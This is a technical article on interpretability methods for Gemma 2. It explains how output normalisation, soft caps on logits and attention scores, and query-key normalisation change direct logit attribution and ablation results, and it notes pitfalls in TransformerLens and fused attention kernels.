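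Ignoring ε, the root mean square of the whole write w lies between the smallest and largest absolute values in the gain. In a pre-norm model, an attention layer can limit its effect at a position by producing a very short vector. In Gemma 2, the norm would lengthen that vector, so the layer can limit its effect only by writing in directions that its gain shrinks or that have little effect on the rest of the model.

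A head's weights still show which tokens it promotes, so the weight-based test that Wang and colleagues ran on the Name Movers, which ranks tokens by their scores, also works on Gemma 2, provided that the calculation includes both the output gain and the final gain. Dividing by s scales all the scores by the same positive factor, which doesn't change their ranking. Converting the scores into logits requires running the model on a real prompt.

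### Removing a head rescales the others

The shared scale s divides what the layer wrote to the residual stream among its heads. It doesn't predict what the layer would write without one of those heads, because removing a head changes s for all the others. The two-head example shows the size of this effect.

| | Head 1 writes | Head 2 writes |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads present | 0.85 | 1.13 |
| Head 1 removed | – | 1.41 |
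| Head 2 removed | 1.41 | – |

Without head 1, the layer's raw output is (0, 4), with a root mean square of 2.83. Head 2's contribution to the residual stream therefore grows from 1.13 to 1.41, even though its raw output hasn't changed.

More generally, let k be the scale of the complete output divided by its scale without the head, so k = s(y) / s(y − h). When the analyst removes the head, the writes of the other heads are all multiplied by k. If the final scale stays frozen, removing the head lowers the logit by

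k × DLA(head) + (1 − k) × DLA(layer)

This has the same form as the identity for the final norm, with the attention layer's contribution in place of the whole logit. It can change the sign of a small contribution. Suppose the layer contributes 2 to a token's logit, 0.05 of it from one head, and k is 1.1. The result is 0.055 − 0.2 = −0.145, so removing a head with a positive contribution would raise the logit.

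The rescaling is most severe when one head dominates its layer. If two heads have raw outputs (100, 0) and (0, 1), the smaller head writes only 0.014 after normalisation. Removing the larger head raises this to 1.41, a hundredfold increase. In a pre-norm model, the smaller head's output would stay the same. An ablation on Gemma 2 can therefore reflect the amplification of minor heads as well as the loss of the major one.

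The analyst computes the head's full direct effect by replacing w with k(w − c) in the final residual vector and recomputing the final scale. This requires only vectors stored during the original run.

Whether an intervention comes before or after the norm matters for the same reason. Halving an attention layer's raw output has no effect on Gemma 2, because the norm restores its length, whereas halving the norm's output halves what the layer adds to the residual stream. Replacing an output with its average over many prompts also gives different results before and after the norm. If the outputs point in different directions, their average is short, and the norm lengthens it only if it is inserted before the norm.

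Zeroing a whole sublayer is an exception. As Vicidomini notes, RMSNorm maps a zero vector to a zero vector, so the sublayer still writes nothing to the residual stream. Ablations of entire attention layers and MLPs therefore carry over from Llama to Gemma 2 without changes.

Senthil Kumar's method intervenes after the norm. To cut the connection between a head and a later component, it replaces the head's scaled contribution with the one from an altered prompt and leaves the other heads' terms in that component's input unchanged. This is suited to studying individual connections, but it gives a different result from deleting the head and letting the model recompute the scale.

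### Comparing two prompts

When an MLP in Gemma 2 contributes more to an output on one prompt than on another, part of the difference can come from the output norm. Vicidomini derived an exact split of the difference into three terms, which separates the norm's part from those of the two halves of the MLP's own calculation.

For neuron n, let aₙ be the gate after the activation function and bₙ the value that multiplies it. Let dₙ be the dot product of the neuron's output row with g ⊙ v, where v is the direction along which the MLP's write is measured. The neuron contributes aₙ × bₙ × dₙ to the total before the norm divides it by s. If p is the sum of these contributions over all neurons and q = 1/s, the MLP's write along v is q × p.

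For two prompts, write Δ for the difference between them and a bar for their average. Then

Δ(q × p) = q̄ × Σₙ dₙ Δaₙ b̄ₙ + q̄ × Σₙ dₙ āₙ Δbₙ + Δq × p̄

The three terms are the effects of the changes in the gates, the values and the scale. The formula works because the difference between two products always equals the sum of each factor's change times the average of the other factor. The split applies that rule once to q × p and once to each a × b.

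For example, suppose only one neuron in an MLP writes along v, with d = 1, and the others affect only the scale.

| | a | b | p | q | Write along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

The write differs by 2. The gate term is 0.375 × 2 × 3 = 2.25, the value term is 0.375 × 2 × (−2) = −1.5, and the norm term is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. An analysis that ignored the scale would leave out the norm term, which is more than half of the difference, and could not trace it to the neurons that lengthened the MLP's output on prompt 2.

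On Gemma 2, Vicidomini compared the sum of the three terms with the recorded write and found a relative error of 5.0 × 10⁻⁷. In pre-norm models the norm term is zero, so the formula reduces to the gate and value terms.

The study applied the split to a direction that separates true statements from false ones, but the split also works for logits. In that case, v is the folded unembedding vector u and q is 1 / (s × r), so the norm term covers changes in both the output scale and the final scale.

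The total is exact, but how it is divided among the terms depends on a convention. Using the averages of the two prompts treats them symmetrically. Starting from prompt 1 and changing the gates, values and scale one after another would give different terms with the same sum. The gate and value terms also have no direct counterpart in a mixture-of-experts layer, where the two prompts may activate different experts and so have no common neurons to compare.

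### What TransformerLens returns for Gemma 2

The TransformerLens functions that split layers into heads and neurons leave out the output norm. `compute_head_results` multiplies each head's result by its block of the output matrix and stores the product, and `stack_head_results` collects these products from all the layers, so both give h instead of c on Gemma 2. Similarly, `get_neuron_results` returns the activation times the neuron's output row.

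Setting `apply_ln=True` doesn't correct this, because it divides by the scale of the norm applied to the residual stream (for DLA, the final norm), not by the scale of an output norm.

The library describes a head result as the amount that a head adds to the residual stream, which is correct for GPT-2 but not for Gemma 2. A comment in the code describes `attn_out` as the sum of the head results plus a bias, while `decompose_resid` treats it as what the layer adds to the stream. These can't both be true for Gemma 2, because the model applies the output norm to the sum before adding it to the stream.

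If `resid_mid` (the stream after the attention layer) minus `resid_pre` (the stream before it) equals `attn_out`, then `attn_out` is what the layer added to the stream and is safe to use for whole-layer attribution. The same test works for `mlp_out`, using `resid_post` minus `resid_mid`. The test is worth repeating on the newer TransformerBridge, even though TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module* describes its recording points as matching those of HookedTransformer.

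Setting `incl_remainder=True` in `stack_head_results` can hide the error. It adds a final term equal to the residual stream minus all the head results, so the terms always add up to the stream, however wrong the head results are. `get_full_resid_decomposition` has no such term. By default it stacks the raw outputs of heads and neurons with the embedding and biases, so on Gemma 2 their sum generally won't match the final residual vector, and comparing the two reveals the problem.

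To correct the head results in each layer, the analyst adds them up to get y and takes the root mean square of y to get s. Multiplying each head result by the output gain and dividing by s gives the component writes, which `logit_attrs` can handle as usual. These writes should sum to the change in the stream from `resid_pre` to `resid_mid`.

The same method works for neurons but can take a lot of memory, because it creates a vector as wide as the residual stream for every neuron at every position. `get_neuron_results` can avoid this by projecting each neuron's output row onto a chosen vector first. Passing it g ⊙ u and dividing the results by s × r gives every neuron's contribution to the logit. This needs a separate call for each layer, because `stack_neuron_results` uses the same vector for all layers and so can't apply each layer's own output gain.

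## Attributing logits that pass through a soft cap

The contributions of Gemma 2's embedding, heads and MLPs add up to a token's raw logit once the output norms are accounted for. But Gemma 2 computes its probabilities from capped logits, which the final soft cap keeps between −30 and +30.

Direct logit attribution (DLA) of raw logits is as exact in a model with a soft cap as in one without, but the raw logits are less directly related to probabilities. In GPT-2, the components' contributions add up to the difference between two tokens' logits, which is the log odds between those tokens. In Gemma 2, the log odds are the difference between the capped logits, and the components' contributions to the raw logits don't add up to it.

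### The cap and its slope

For a cap of c, the function and its slope are

capped = c × tanh(raw / c)

slope = 1 − tanh²(raw / c)

The slope is the rate at which the capped logit changes with the raw logit. It equals 1 at a raw logit of 0 and falls towards 0 in both directions. The table gives values for c = 30.

| Raw logit | Capped logit | Slope | Capped ÷ raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.65 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
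| 20 | 17.48 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 22.85 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 42 | 26.56 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 60 | 28.92 | 0.07 | 0.48 |

The slope falls much faster than the ratio in the last column. At a raw logit of 42, the capped logit is still nearly two thirds of the raw one, but a small further increase in the raw logit has only about a fifth of the effect it would have without the cap. An analyst can also compute the slope from a model's output, as 1 − (capped / 30)².

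The *Gemma 2* report credits the soft cap to a 2016 paper by Bello and colleagues and includes no experiment measuring the cap's effect on the model.

### What the cap leaves intact

The capped logit always rises with the raw logit, so capping never changes how the tokens rank by logit or probability. However, rounding can produce ties. The 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32, so raw logits of 59 and 60 both become 28.875 after capping.

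DLA of the raw logit also remains exact, provided that the analyst compares the summed contributions with the raw logit. TransformerLens applies the cap immediately after the unembedding, so it returns capped logits, while the contributions from its attribution functions add up to the raw logit. If the analyst divides that sum by the capped logit, the reconstruction ratio would appear to be 20 / 17.48 = 1.14 for a raw logit of 20, and 1.58 for a raw logit of 42. An analyst could easily mistake this discrepancy for the error that comes from leaving out an output norm.

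The safest way to get the raw logit is to record the vector after the final normalisation and take its dot product with the token's unembedding vector. The analyst can also invert the cap:

raw = (c / 2) × ln((c + capped) / (c − capped))

Recovering raw logits by inverting the soft cap works well at 32-bit precision, but close to the cap it magnifies rounding errors. A capped logit stored in bfloat16 as 28.875 could have come from any raw logit between about 58.5 and 60.2.

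### A shared constant now matters

The overall level of GPT-2's logits is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to all of them does not change the softmax output. According to *Every Component Is a Lookup*, the raw logit of GPT-2's target token is around −100, and a method whose credits add up to that number would use them to account for the shared offset.

In Gemma 2, a constant added to the raw logits passes through the cap before it reaches the softmax. Suppose tokens A and B have raw logits of 20 and 15.

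| Raw logits of A and B | Capped logits | Capped gap | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 15 | 17.48 and 13.86 | 3.62 | 37 to 1 |
| 30 and 25 | 22.85 and 20.47 | 2.38 | 11 to 1 |

The raw gap is 5 in both rows, which would give odds of 148:1 without a cap. Adding 10 to both raw logits moves them to a flatter part of the curve and reduces the odds from 37:1 to 11:1. An offset like GPT-2's would remove the preference almost entirely, since raw logits of −100 and −105 differ by only 0.02 after capping.

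Adding the same amount to both logits can narrow or widen the capped gap, depending on where they start. Raw logits of −15 and −20 also have a capped gap of 3.62, but adding 10 to both moves them towards zero, where the curve is steeper, and widens the gap to 4.69.

A component that adds the same amount to every raw logit therefore has no effect on GPT-2's predictions but can change Gemma 2's confidence. Attributing a raw logit difference assigns such a component zero contribution, as it did for the entropy neurons that act through the final normalisation scale. Gemma 2 could also regulate its confidence through the cap, but raw logit differences can't show whether it does.

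### Centring the unembedding changes the model

Centring the unembedding subtracts the average raw logit over the vocabulary from every raw logit. If that average is −10, centring raises each raw logit by 10, and the odds in the table fall from 37 to 11. The average varies from prompt to prompt, so the analyst can't undo the change with one fixed correction.

In a model with a final cap, centring changes the log-probabilities, contrary to the TransformerLens documentation for the centring function. The guide to compatibility mode says only that centring doesn't affect which token ranks highest, which is still true because neither the shift nor the cap changes the order of the tokens.

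In TransformerLens, `from_pretrained` switches centring off when a model has a final cap, but two other methods do not check for one. `load_and_process_state_dict` processes weights that the user supplies, and `process_weights_` processes a model's current weights, for example after further training. Both turn centring on by default and pass the setting to the library's shared processing function, whose documentation mentions no exception for capped models. Anyone who uses these methods on a fine-tuned Gemma 2 should set `center_unembed=False`. Comparing log-probabilities on a few prompts before and after processing will show whether the unembedding has been centred anyway.

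Centring a separate copy of the unembedding vectors for attribution is safe because the model doesn't use that copy. However, the total of the centred contributions is not a valid input to the cap. If the raw logit is 20 and the average logit is −10, the centred total is 30, and capping it gives 22.85 instead of the model's 17.48.

### Three ways to credit a component

An analyst who wants to express a component's contribution in units of the capped logit has to choose a rule. Let x be the raw logit, d the component's DLA and f the cap. The table compares three rules for a component with a DLA of 5.

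| Rule | Formula | Credit at x = 20 | Credit at x = 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local slope | d × slope at x | 3.30 | 1.08 |
| Average slope | d × f(x) / x | 4.37 | 3.16 |
| Removal | f(x) − f(x − d) | 3.62 | 1.25 |

The local slope shows how the capped logit would change if the component wrote slightly more or less. Strengthening its write by 1% would raise the capped logit by about 0.033 at x = 20, if the final scale stayed fixed. Software that computes gradients through the cap uses this rule automatically. The credits it assigns add up to less than the capped logit, and the shortfall grows as the curve flattens. They total 13.2 out of 17.48 at a raw logit of 20, and only 9.1 out of 26.56 at 42. A component can therefore supply much of a very large logit and receive almost no credit. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives a similar reason for attributing logits instead of probabilities,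 since gradients through the softmax vanish when a model is very confident.

Multiplying each component's raw contribution by the average slope between 0 and x, which is f(x) / x, gives credits that add up exactly to the capped logit. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input, gives the same credits when the baseline is zero and the final scale is frozen. But each component's share of the capped logit is the same as its share of the raw logit, so for a single token this rule only rescales the contributions and adds no new information about the components.

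This rule also requires a cap that maps 0 to 0. The shifted sigmoid in Limite 1B maps a raw logit of 0 to about 15.2. To keep the sum exact, an analyst would treat that 15.2 as a constant and divide only the rest of the capped logit among the components.

Removing a component shows what the capped logit would have been without it. If the component has a DLA of 5 and the final scale is held fixed, removing it lowers the raw logit from 20 to 15 and the capped logit from 17.48 to 13.86. The effects of separate removals don't sum to the capped logit either. If four components each supply 5 of the 20, their separate removals total 14.48. Adding the four one at a time to a raw logit of 0 raises the capped logit by 4.95, 4.69, 4.22 and 3.62, which does total 17.48. Removal credits each component with only the last and smallest of these steps, as if it had been added after the others.

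Removal also gives credits of different sizes to components that raise and lower the raw logit by the same amount. At a raw logit of 20, removing a component that contributes +5 lowers the capped logit by 3.62, but removing one that contributes −5 raises it by only 2.99. The two slope rules give these two components equal and opposite credits.

To remove a component completely, the analyst must also recompute the final scale. The earlier formula gives the direct effect on the raw logit, and the cap is applied after subtracting that effect. Suppose the raw logit is 20, the component's DLA is 5, and k, the ratio of the final scale with the component to the scale without it, is 1.05. The direct effect is 1.05 × 5 − 0.05 × 20 = 4.25, which leaves a raw logit of 15.75. The capped logit therefore falls by f(20) − f(15.75) = 3.04. This is the prediction to compare with an experiment that deletes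 the component's write at the end of the model.

With a frozen scale, all three rules rank the components for one token on one prompt in the same order as raw DLA, so an analyst who only wants to know which heads contribute most to the logit of "Paris" can use any of the three.

### Differences between capped logits

The choice matters more when an analyst compares two tokens, because each token has its own slope. If A and B again have raw logits of 20 and 15, and a component contributes 5.5 to A and 5 to B, the component raises A's raw logit by 0.5 more than B's.

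| Method | Contribution to A minus B |
|---|---|
| Raw logits | +0.50 |
| Local slope of each logit | −0.30 |
| Average slope of each logit | +0.19 |
| Capped gap ÷ raw gap | +0.36 |
| Removal | −0.20 |

Removing the component leaves raw logits of 14.5 and 10 and widens the capped gap from 3.62 to 3.82, so the component reduces the model's preference for A. Raw attribution gives the wrong sign for this effect because the component adds slightly more to A's raw logit than to B's. The component also pushes both logits up the curve, which compresses the gap between them.

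The fourth method multiplies every raw difference by 3.62 / 5 = 0.72, the ratio of the capped gap to the raw gap. Its credits add up exactly to the capped gap, as do those of the method that applies an average slope to each logit separately. But the fourth method gives the component +0.36 and the average-slope method gives it +0.19, so we can't tell which attribution is right by checking that the credits add up.

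The methods also give different results for contributions shared by both logits. A component that adds 5 to both logits gets a credit of 0 from the ratio of the gaps and −0.25 from the separate average slopes, while removing it would widen the capped gap by 0.60. Only removal directly shows what the model would have preferred without a component.

### How far Gemma 2's logits go into the cap

The cap hardly matters when raw logits rarely exceed 10, but *Whose Effect Is It?*, by Toygar Tanyel and Serkan Ayvaz, reports values several times larger. The study concerns activation patching, which involves copying all or part of a model's internal state from one prompt's run into another's and measuring the change in the output. Of the fourteen models it covers, only Gemma 2 9B caps its final logits.

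Tanyel and Ayvaz took the final residual vectors for pairs of prompts with different expected answers, and computed the raw logits of both answers at the midpoint between the two vectors. The median absolute value of these logits was 42, or 1.4 times the cap. At that value the soft cap's slope is 0.22, so the cap shrinks small differences in the raw logit by almost four fifths.

The model did not produce the midpoint vector for any prompt. But the raw logits there were typically only about 1.3 units further from zero than the average of each pair's two real values, so the real logits must also have been large enough for the cap to compress them strongly. The figure covers only the expected answers to the study's test prompts.

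The cap also made a prediction less accurate than it was in the uncapped models. Tanyel and Ayvaz predicted how far patching a single direction of the final residual vector could move the log-odds between two answers. They used the angle between the average change in that vector and the direction to which the output is most sensitive. On tasks with two possible answers, the median error was between 2.1% and 5.6% in each uncapped model, but 28% in Gemma 2.

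The prediction assumes that the most sensitive direction is nearly the same for every pair of prompts. For a raw logit difference with a frozen final scale, it is u_A − u_B, the difference between the two folded unembedding vectors. With the cap it becomes

slope_A × u_A − slope_B × u_B

and the slopes vary from prompt to prompt. If A has a raw logit of 42 and B has one of 30, the slopes are 0.22 and 0.42, so lowering B's raw logit by a small amount increases the preference for A about twice as much as raising A's by the same amount.

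To isolate the effect of the cap, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed it from the final logits and left the weights, prompts and internal states unchanged. The table gives four of their measures, with medians over tasks where applicable.

| Measure | With the cap | Without the cap | Three other large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of a linear estimate from the total effect of switching prompts | 0.061 | 0.033 | 0.025–0.039 |
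| Share of tasks where a trained direction beat the linear maximum | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Error of the angle's estimate of the linear maximum (logarithmic) | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.046–0.050 |
| How far prompts share one sensitive direction (1 is complete) | 0.98049 | 0.99988 | 0.99995–0.99996 |

Without the cap, Gemma 2 behaves much more like the other models, although the third and fourth measures don't quite reach the other models' range. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that the cap explains most of the difference but not all. Their comparison doesn't include the value of the 28% error without the cap, so it is less certain how much of that error the cap causes.

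The 28% describes a prediction about the best direction to patch, found by a search. It is not an error rate for DLA, which divides up a logit that the model has already produced. The finding about how far the logits sit into the cap also applies to DLA, because a component's contribution passes through the same cap whatever method an analyst uses to study it.

According to the study, the error arises because the midpoint between two vectors of similar length is shorter than either, and the final normalisation lengthens it again. This moves the raw logits further from zero, where the cap is flatter, so a linear estimate based on the slope at the midpoint is too low. The cap's share of the error was 0.136 on a logarithmic scale, but would have been 0.030 without this effect. Checking the frozen scale and the cap separately can therefore understate their combined error, which is another reason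 to recompute both when estimating the effect of a removal.

An exploratory result on sentences with "ever" as a possible answer shows how unevenly the cap can affect increases and decreases in a logit. The largest effect of patching a single direction was 44 units of log-odds in Gemma 2, compared with 20 to 21 in the three other large models. Lowering the logit of "ever" accounted for 41 of the 44 units in Gemma 2 and for 17 units in the other models. A capped logit of 26.6 can rise by at most 3.4 but can fall by more than 50, so large changes in preference have to come mostly from lowering a token's logit.

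### When raw logits are enough

Raw logits are enough to find which components write in favour of a token. For example, *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models* (2025) studied how the smallest Gemma 2 continues a phrase beginning with "with", which can name either an instrument or an attribute. For each of the model's 208 attention heads, it used the unembedding to compute a contribution to each of the two continuations, then subtracted one from the other. These differences show which continuation a head's output favours before the cap. They can help identify candidate heads for an intervention, but they aren't changes in the model's log-odds.

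Raw logits are also a good approximation when they are small for both tokens, because the slope of the cap stays above roughly 0.9 for raw logits below about 10 in absolute value. A quick check is whether both capped logits lie between −9.5 and 9.5. Evidence from Gemma 2 9B suggests that the leading candidates will often fall outside this range.

The same contribution to a raw logit can have different effects on the capped logit on different prompts. If a head contributes 5 to a raw logit of 20 on one prompt and 5 to a raw logit of 42 on another, removing it would lower the capped logit by 3.62 on the first prompt and by 1.25 on the second. Averaging raw contributions over many prompts hides this difference, and prompts with the largest raw logits can dominate the average even though the cap compresses them most. Publishing the raw and capped logits of both tokens with the contributions lets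 readers convert between raw and capped effects.

Switching off the final cap in the configuration is a convenient way to obtain raw logits, because it leaves the residual stream unchanged. (Switching off the separate cap on attention scores would change the stream.) But the resulting probabilities belong to a different and usually more confident model. In the example above, the odds of A over B would be 148 to 1 instead of 37 to 1. Claims about how confident Gemma 2 is, or how much a component changes its confidence, must therefore be based on the capped logits.

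## Decomposing attention scores under caps and query-key normalisation

Gemma 2's other soft cap keeps attention scores between −50 and +50. Direct logit attribution (DLA) takes the resulting attention weights as observed, so this cap doesn't affect how DLA splits a logit among the heads. For the same reason, the decomposition that Liang and colleagues derived for Gemma 2 has no cap term.

The cap matters when an analyst asks why a head attended where it did. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give an example in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An earlier method from the same group, which also held attention weights fixed, traced this output to the first "Sally" but couldn't show why the heads attended to that word and not another.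 The group says this gap made the analysis useless on many prompts.

### Splitting an uncapped score

A head computes a query vector at the position that attends and a key vector at each position it can attend to. The raw score is the dot product of the query at position i and the key at position j, divided by a constant m. In the smallest Gemma 2, m is 16, the square root of the head size. The configuration stores m² separately from the head size, as `query_pre_attn_scalar`, so an analyst should use that value.

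Because the residual stream is a sum, the score splits into pairs of component writes, with a at position i and b at position j:

score = Σₐ Σ_b [((g ⊙ a) W_Q) Rᵢ] · [((g ⊙ b) W_K) Rⱼ] / (m × rᵢ × rⱼ)

Here g is the gain of the attention layer's input norm, rᵢ and rⱼ are its scales at the two positions, and W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. The rotations Rᵢ and Rⱼ encode position. They are fixed for a given pair of positions, so the sum equals the raw score once the analyst freezes the two scales.

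Each term pairs one write on the query side with one on the key side. In the last block of the smallest Gemma 2 model, each position has received 226 writes (the embedding, 200 heads and 25 MLPs), so a single score has 51,076 pairs. Analysts usually sort the pairs by size or sum them over all the writes on one side.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) used this kind of split to study head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the heads that lowered the logit of the correct name in the "Mary and John" sentences. It decomposed the difference between the head's attention scores for the correct name and for the first mention of the other name. The largest contributions came from two Name Mover heads, 9.6 and 9.9, on the query side and from the first MLP on the key side. Head 10.7 therefore seems to attend to a name because earlier heads have already promoted it.

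Kamath and colleagues pair learned features instead of components. These features are directions in the residual stream that a separately trained network finds, and many have a recognisable meaning. In the "Aunt Sally" example, features on the "Sally" token for the name of an aunt or uncle raised the relevant heads' attention scores. When the group removed those features from only the heads' keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

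Features don't explain the whole score, so a split by feature includes an error term. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) likewise measures how much of a score its features leave unexplained. A split by component has no error term, but it may be harder to interpret because one head or MLP can write many things at once.

Kamath and colleagues also point out that a score alone doesn't explain an attention weight, because the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at all the positions. An analyst has to explain why one key's score is higher than the others.

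### What the cap of 50 changes

In Gemma 2, the raw score still splits exactly into contributions, but the softmax receives 50 × tanh(raw / 50). Raw scores of 40 and 30 become 33.20 and 26.85, so a gap of 10 shrinks to 6.35. Contributions to the difference between the raw scores still add up to 10, not to the 6.35 that determines the weights.

With a cap, terms that are equal for every key also stop cancelling in the softmax. Without one, they cancel like a constant added to all the output logits. GPT-2's key bias produces such a term, because its dot product with a given query is the same at every key position. Gemma 2 has no key bias, and its rotations make most terms vary with position, but a component that writes similar vectors everywhere can still add a nearly constant amount to the scores.

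Suppose a head's raw score is 40 for one key and 30 for each of 1,000 others, and a single term contributes 25 to each of these scores.

| Scores | Preferred key | Each other key | Gap | Weight on preferred key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 40 | 30 | 10 | 96% |
| No cap, shared term removed | 15 | 5 | 10 | 96% |
| Cap of 50 | 33.20 | 26.85 | 6.35 | 36% |
| Cap of 50, shared term removed | 14.57 | 4.98 | 9.58 | 94% |

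The shared term has no effect without the cap, but with the cap it reduces the weight on the preferred key from 94% to 36%. An analyst who discarded shared terms, as is reasonable for GPT-2, would miss the main reason this head spreads its attention so widely.

The rules for crediting components under the final cap work here too, with 50 in place of 30, but the softmax adds a second nonlinearity after the cap. Removing a term and recomputing the attention weights is often more informative. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) removes a feature from the input to a head's query, recomputes the weights with the keys unchanged, and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the new weights differ from the old ones. This method handles any cap or normalisation correctly, but the effects of separate removals don't add up to a total.

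*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) examines how attention changes when researchers inject a concept into a model's activations. It splits the change in each attention score into two terms, then edits the scores directly by removing either term. The key term is the change in the key multiplied by the new query, and the query term is the change in the query multiplied by the old key. The two terms add up exactly to the change in the score, but the key term also includes the interaction between the two changes. Over the full context, removing the query term changed the attention weights 0.63 to 1.63 times as much as removing the key term.

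On Gemma 2, an analyst has to subtract the term from the raw score and then apply the cap again. In TransformerLens, the raw score is the dot product of `hook_rot_q` and `hook_rot_k`, divided by m. According to *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026), the library records `hook_attn_scores` only after it divides by m, applies the cap and masks the positions that the head can't attend to. Subtracting the shared 25 from those recorded scores would leave the weight in the table at 36% instead of raising it to 94%.

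### Query-key normalisation

According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Gemma 3 replaced Gemma 2's soft-capping with query-key normalisation. Both methods address the same problem. *IMU-1* (2026) explains that queries and keys can keep growing during training, which produces large scores that saturate the softmax. Almost all of the attention weight then falls on one position, which can make training diverge, according to *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024). Soft-capping limits the score after the dot product, whereas query-key normalisation limits the lengths of the query and key vectors before it.

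In the usual form, the model applies an RMSNorm to each head's query and another to its key, before the rotations:

q̂ = γ_q ⊙ q / ρ_q and k̂ = γ_k ⊙ k / ρ_k

where ρ_q and ρ_k are the root mean squares of q and k, and the γs are learned gains. Each pair of writes keeps its place in the sum, with the gains applied to its two vectors and the total divided by ρ_q × ρ_k. The raw score is therefore bilinear (linear in the query-side writes and in the key-side writes) only while the analyst holds these scales fixed.

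The extra norm makes the input scale rᵢ redundant for the query. Doubling rᵢ would halve both q and ρ_q, leaving q̂ unchanged except for the effect of the small constant ε. An analyst can therefore omit rᵢ and divide (g ⊙ x) W_Q by its own root mean square, where x is the residual stream at the query position. The same applies to the key.

The query's scale is the same for every key, so a longer raw query doesn't sharpen the head's attention as it would in Llama. Each key has its own scale, so a write at one position can change that position's score even if it contributes nothing to the dot product.

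For example, take a head of size 2 with all gains equal to 1, m = √2 and a normalised query of (1.41, 0). A key with two parts, (2, 0) and (0, 2), has a root mean square of 2 and normalises to (1, 1), which gives a score of 1. The split assigns zero to the second part because it is orthogonal to the query. Without that part, the key would normalise to (1.41, 0) and the score would be 1.41. The second part lowers the score by lengthening the key before normalisation, much as entropy neurons lower logits by lengthening the final residual vector.

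The identity for the final norm also gives the exact effect of removing part of a key if we replace the logit with the score and compute k from the key's scale. In the example, k is 1.41 and the second part contributes 0, so its effect on the score is −0.41. This matches the score's rise from 1 to 1.41 when that part is removed.

Large attention scores are easier to decompose under query-key normalisation than under a cap. If the normalisation scales are frozen, the contributions add up to the score that the softmax uses, and a term that is equal for every key cancels, as it does in GPT-2. No frozen quantity gives both properties for the cap, unless one adopts a convention such as the average slope. Small scores are easier to decompose under the cap, because its slope stays above 0.9 for raw scores within about 16 of zero, whereas query-key normalisation rescales every query and key regardless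 of size.

With gains of 1, a head size of 256 and m = 16, normalised vectors can't produce a score beyond ±16, so the head would never reach the strongly curved part of Gemma 2's cap. Learned gains can raise that limit. *Methods of improving LLM training stability* also proposes using query-key normalisation and a cap in the same layer, which would require an analyst to freeze the normalisation scales and then account for the cap.

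Implementations differ in ways that affect the split:

- IMU-1 uses a single learned multiplier where the formula above has gain vectors and a division by m. The version in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* has gain vectors, which all the heads share.
- OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 normalise the queries of all heads together as one long vector, and do the same with the keys, as TransformerLens's code shows. A write that lengthens one head's query therefore shrinks the queries of the others.
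- Qwen3 dropped the query, key and value biases of Qwen2 when it adopted query-key normalisation, according to *The novelty exposed* (2026). The split for Qwen2 needs bias terms that the one for Qwen3 doesn't.
- Gemma 3 uses two sets of rotations, one for layers that attend only to nearby text and another for layers that attend to the whole context. The analyst has to rotate each write with the set that its layer uses.

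In TransformerLens, `hook_q` and `hook_k` record the vectors before query-key normalisation, and `hook_rot_q` and `hook_rot_k` record them after both normalisation and rotation. The library's `QK` property multiplies the query and key matrices together. According to its documentation, this product alone determines the attention pattern because the dot product involves no nonlinearity. On Gemma 3, however, the product omits the gains, scales and rotations.

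### Kernels that leave out the cap

Even a correct split can describe scores that the released model never computed. Most models run attention through a fused kernel such as FlashAttention, which combines the dot products, softmax and weighted sum in one operation and never stores the full table of scores. A kernel with no option for a cap will skip it.

When Gemma 2 came out, a user named nalf3in2 reported in *Flash attention 2 is not working* that the 9B model crashed. A member of the Gemma team replied that the attention cap was incompatible with FlashAttention, and that users had to disable the cap to use FlashAttention. The user then switched off `final_logit_softcapping`, which caps the output logits, but the attention cap has its own setting, `attn_logit_softcapping`.

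Hugging Face's lysandre, in *Default attention to eager implementation*, blamed most of the problems with Gemma 2 on fused kernels being on by default. The change switched the default to "eager" attention, which computes each step separately and applies the cap. In llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, the commit *llama* added both caps and disabled FlashAttention for Gemma 2.

Support for the cap has since improved, but a kernel also needs to receive the cap's value. kitaekatt, in *fix(gguf): Extract attn_logit_softcapping from GGUF metadata*, traced garbage output from Gemma 2 in the vLLM library to a loader that didn't pass the value on. The kernel supported caps but applied none when the value was missing. Other settings can be lost in the same way. *Fix GPT2 attention scaling ignored in SDPA/FlashAttention* corrected a bug that made fused kernels ignore two of GPT-2's options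 for scaling attention scores.

Loading Gemma 2 with `attn_implementation="eager"` is the safest choice for analysis, particularly in TransformerBridge, which runs Hugging Face's code. The older HookedTransformer applies the cap in its own code. Hugging Face's *Gemma2* documentation lists 50 as the default cap, but one of its examples loads the 27B model with a fused kernel, so the configuration alone doesn't show whether a given run applied the cap. Setting the attention cap to 1 and rerunning a prompt tests this directly. If the logits don't change, the kernel isn't applying the cap.

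### How often scores reach the cap

The *Gemma 2* report doesn't say how often attention scores come close to 50, and the other evidence is indirect, inconsistent and includes no measurements. The Gemma team member expected minimal performance differences without the cap, which would suggest that few important scores reach the curved part. But in *Default to 'eager' attention implementation*, a maintainer wrote that running without capped attention would have given bad results, and kitaekatt blamed the missing cap for unusable output. Model size may explain some of the disagreement, since the first comment answered a user of the 9B model and the example in the second discussion loads the 27B.

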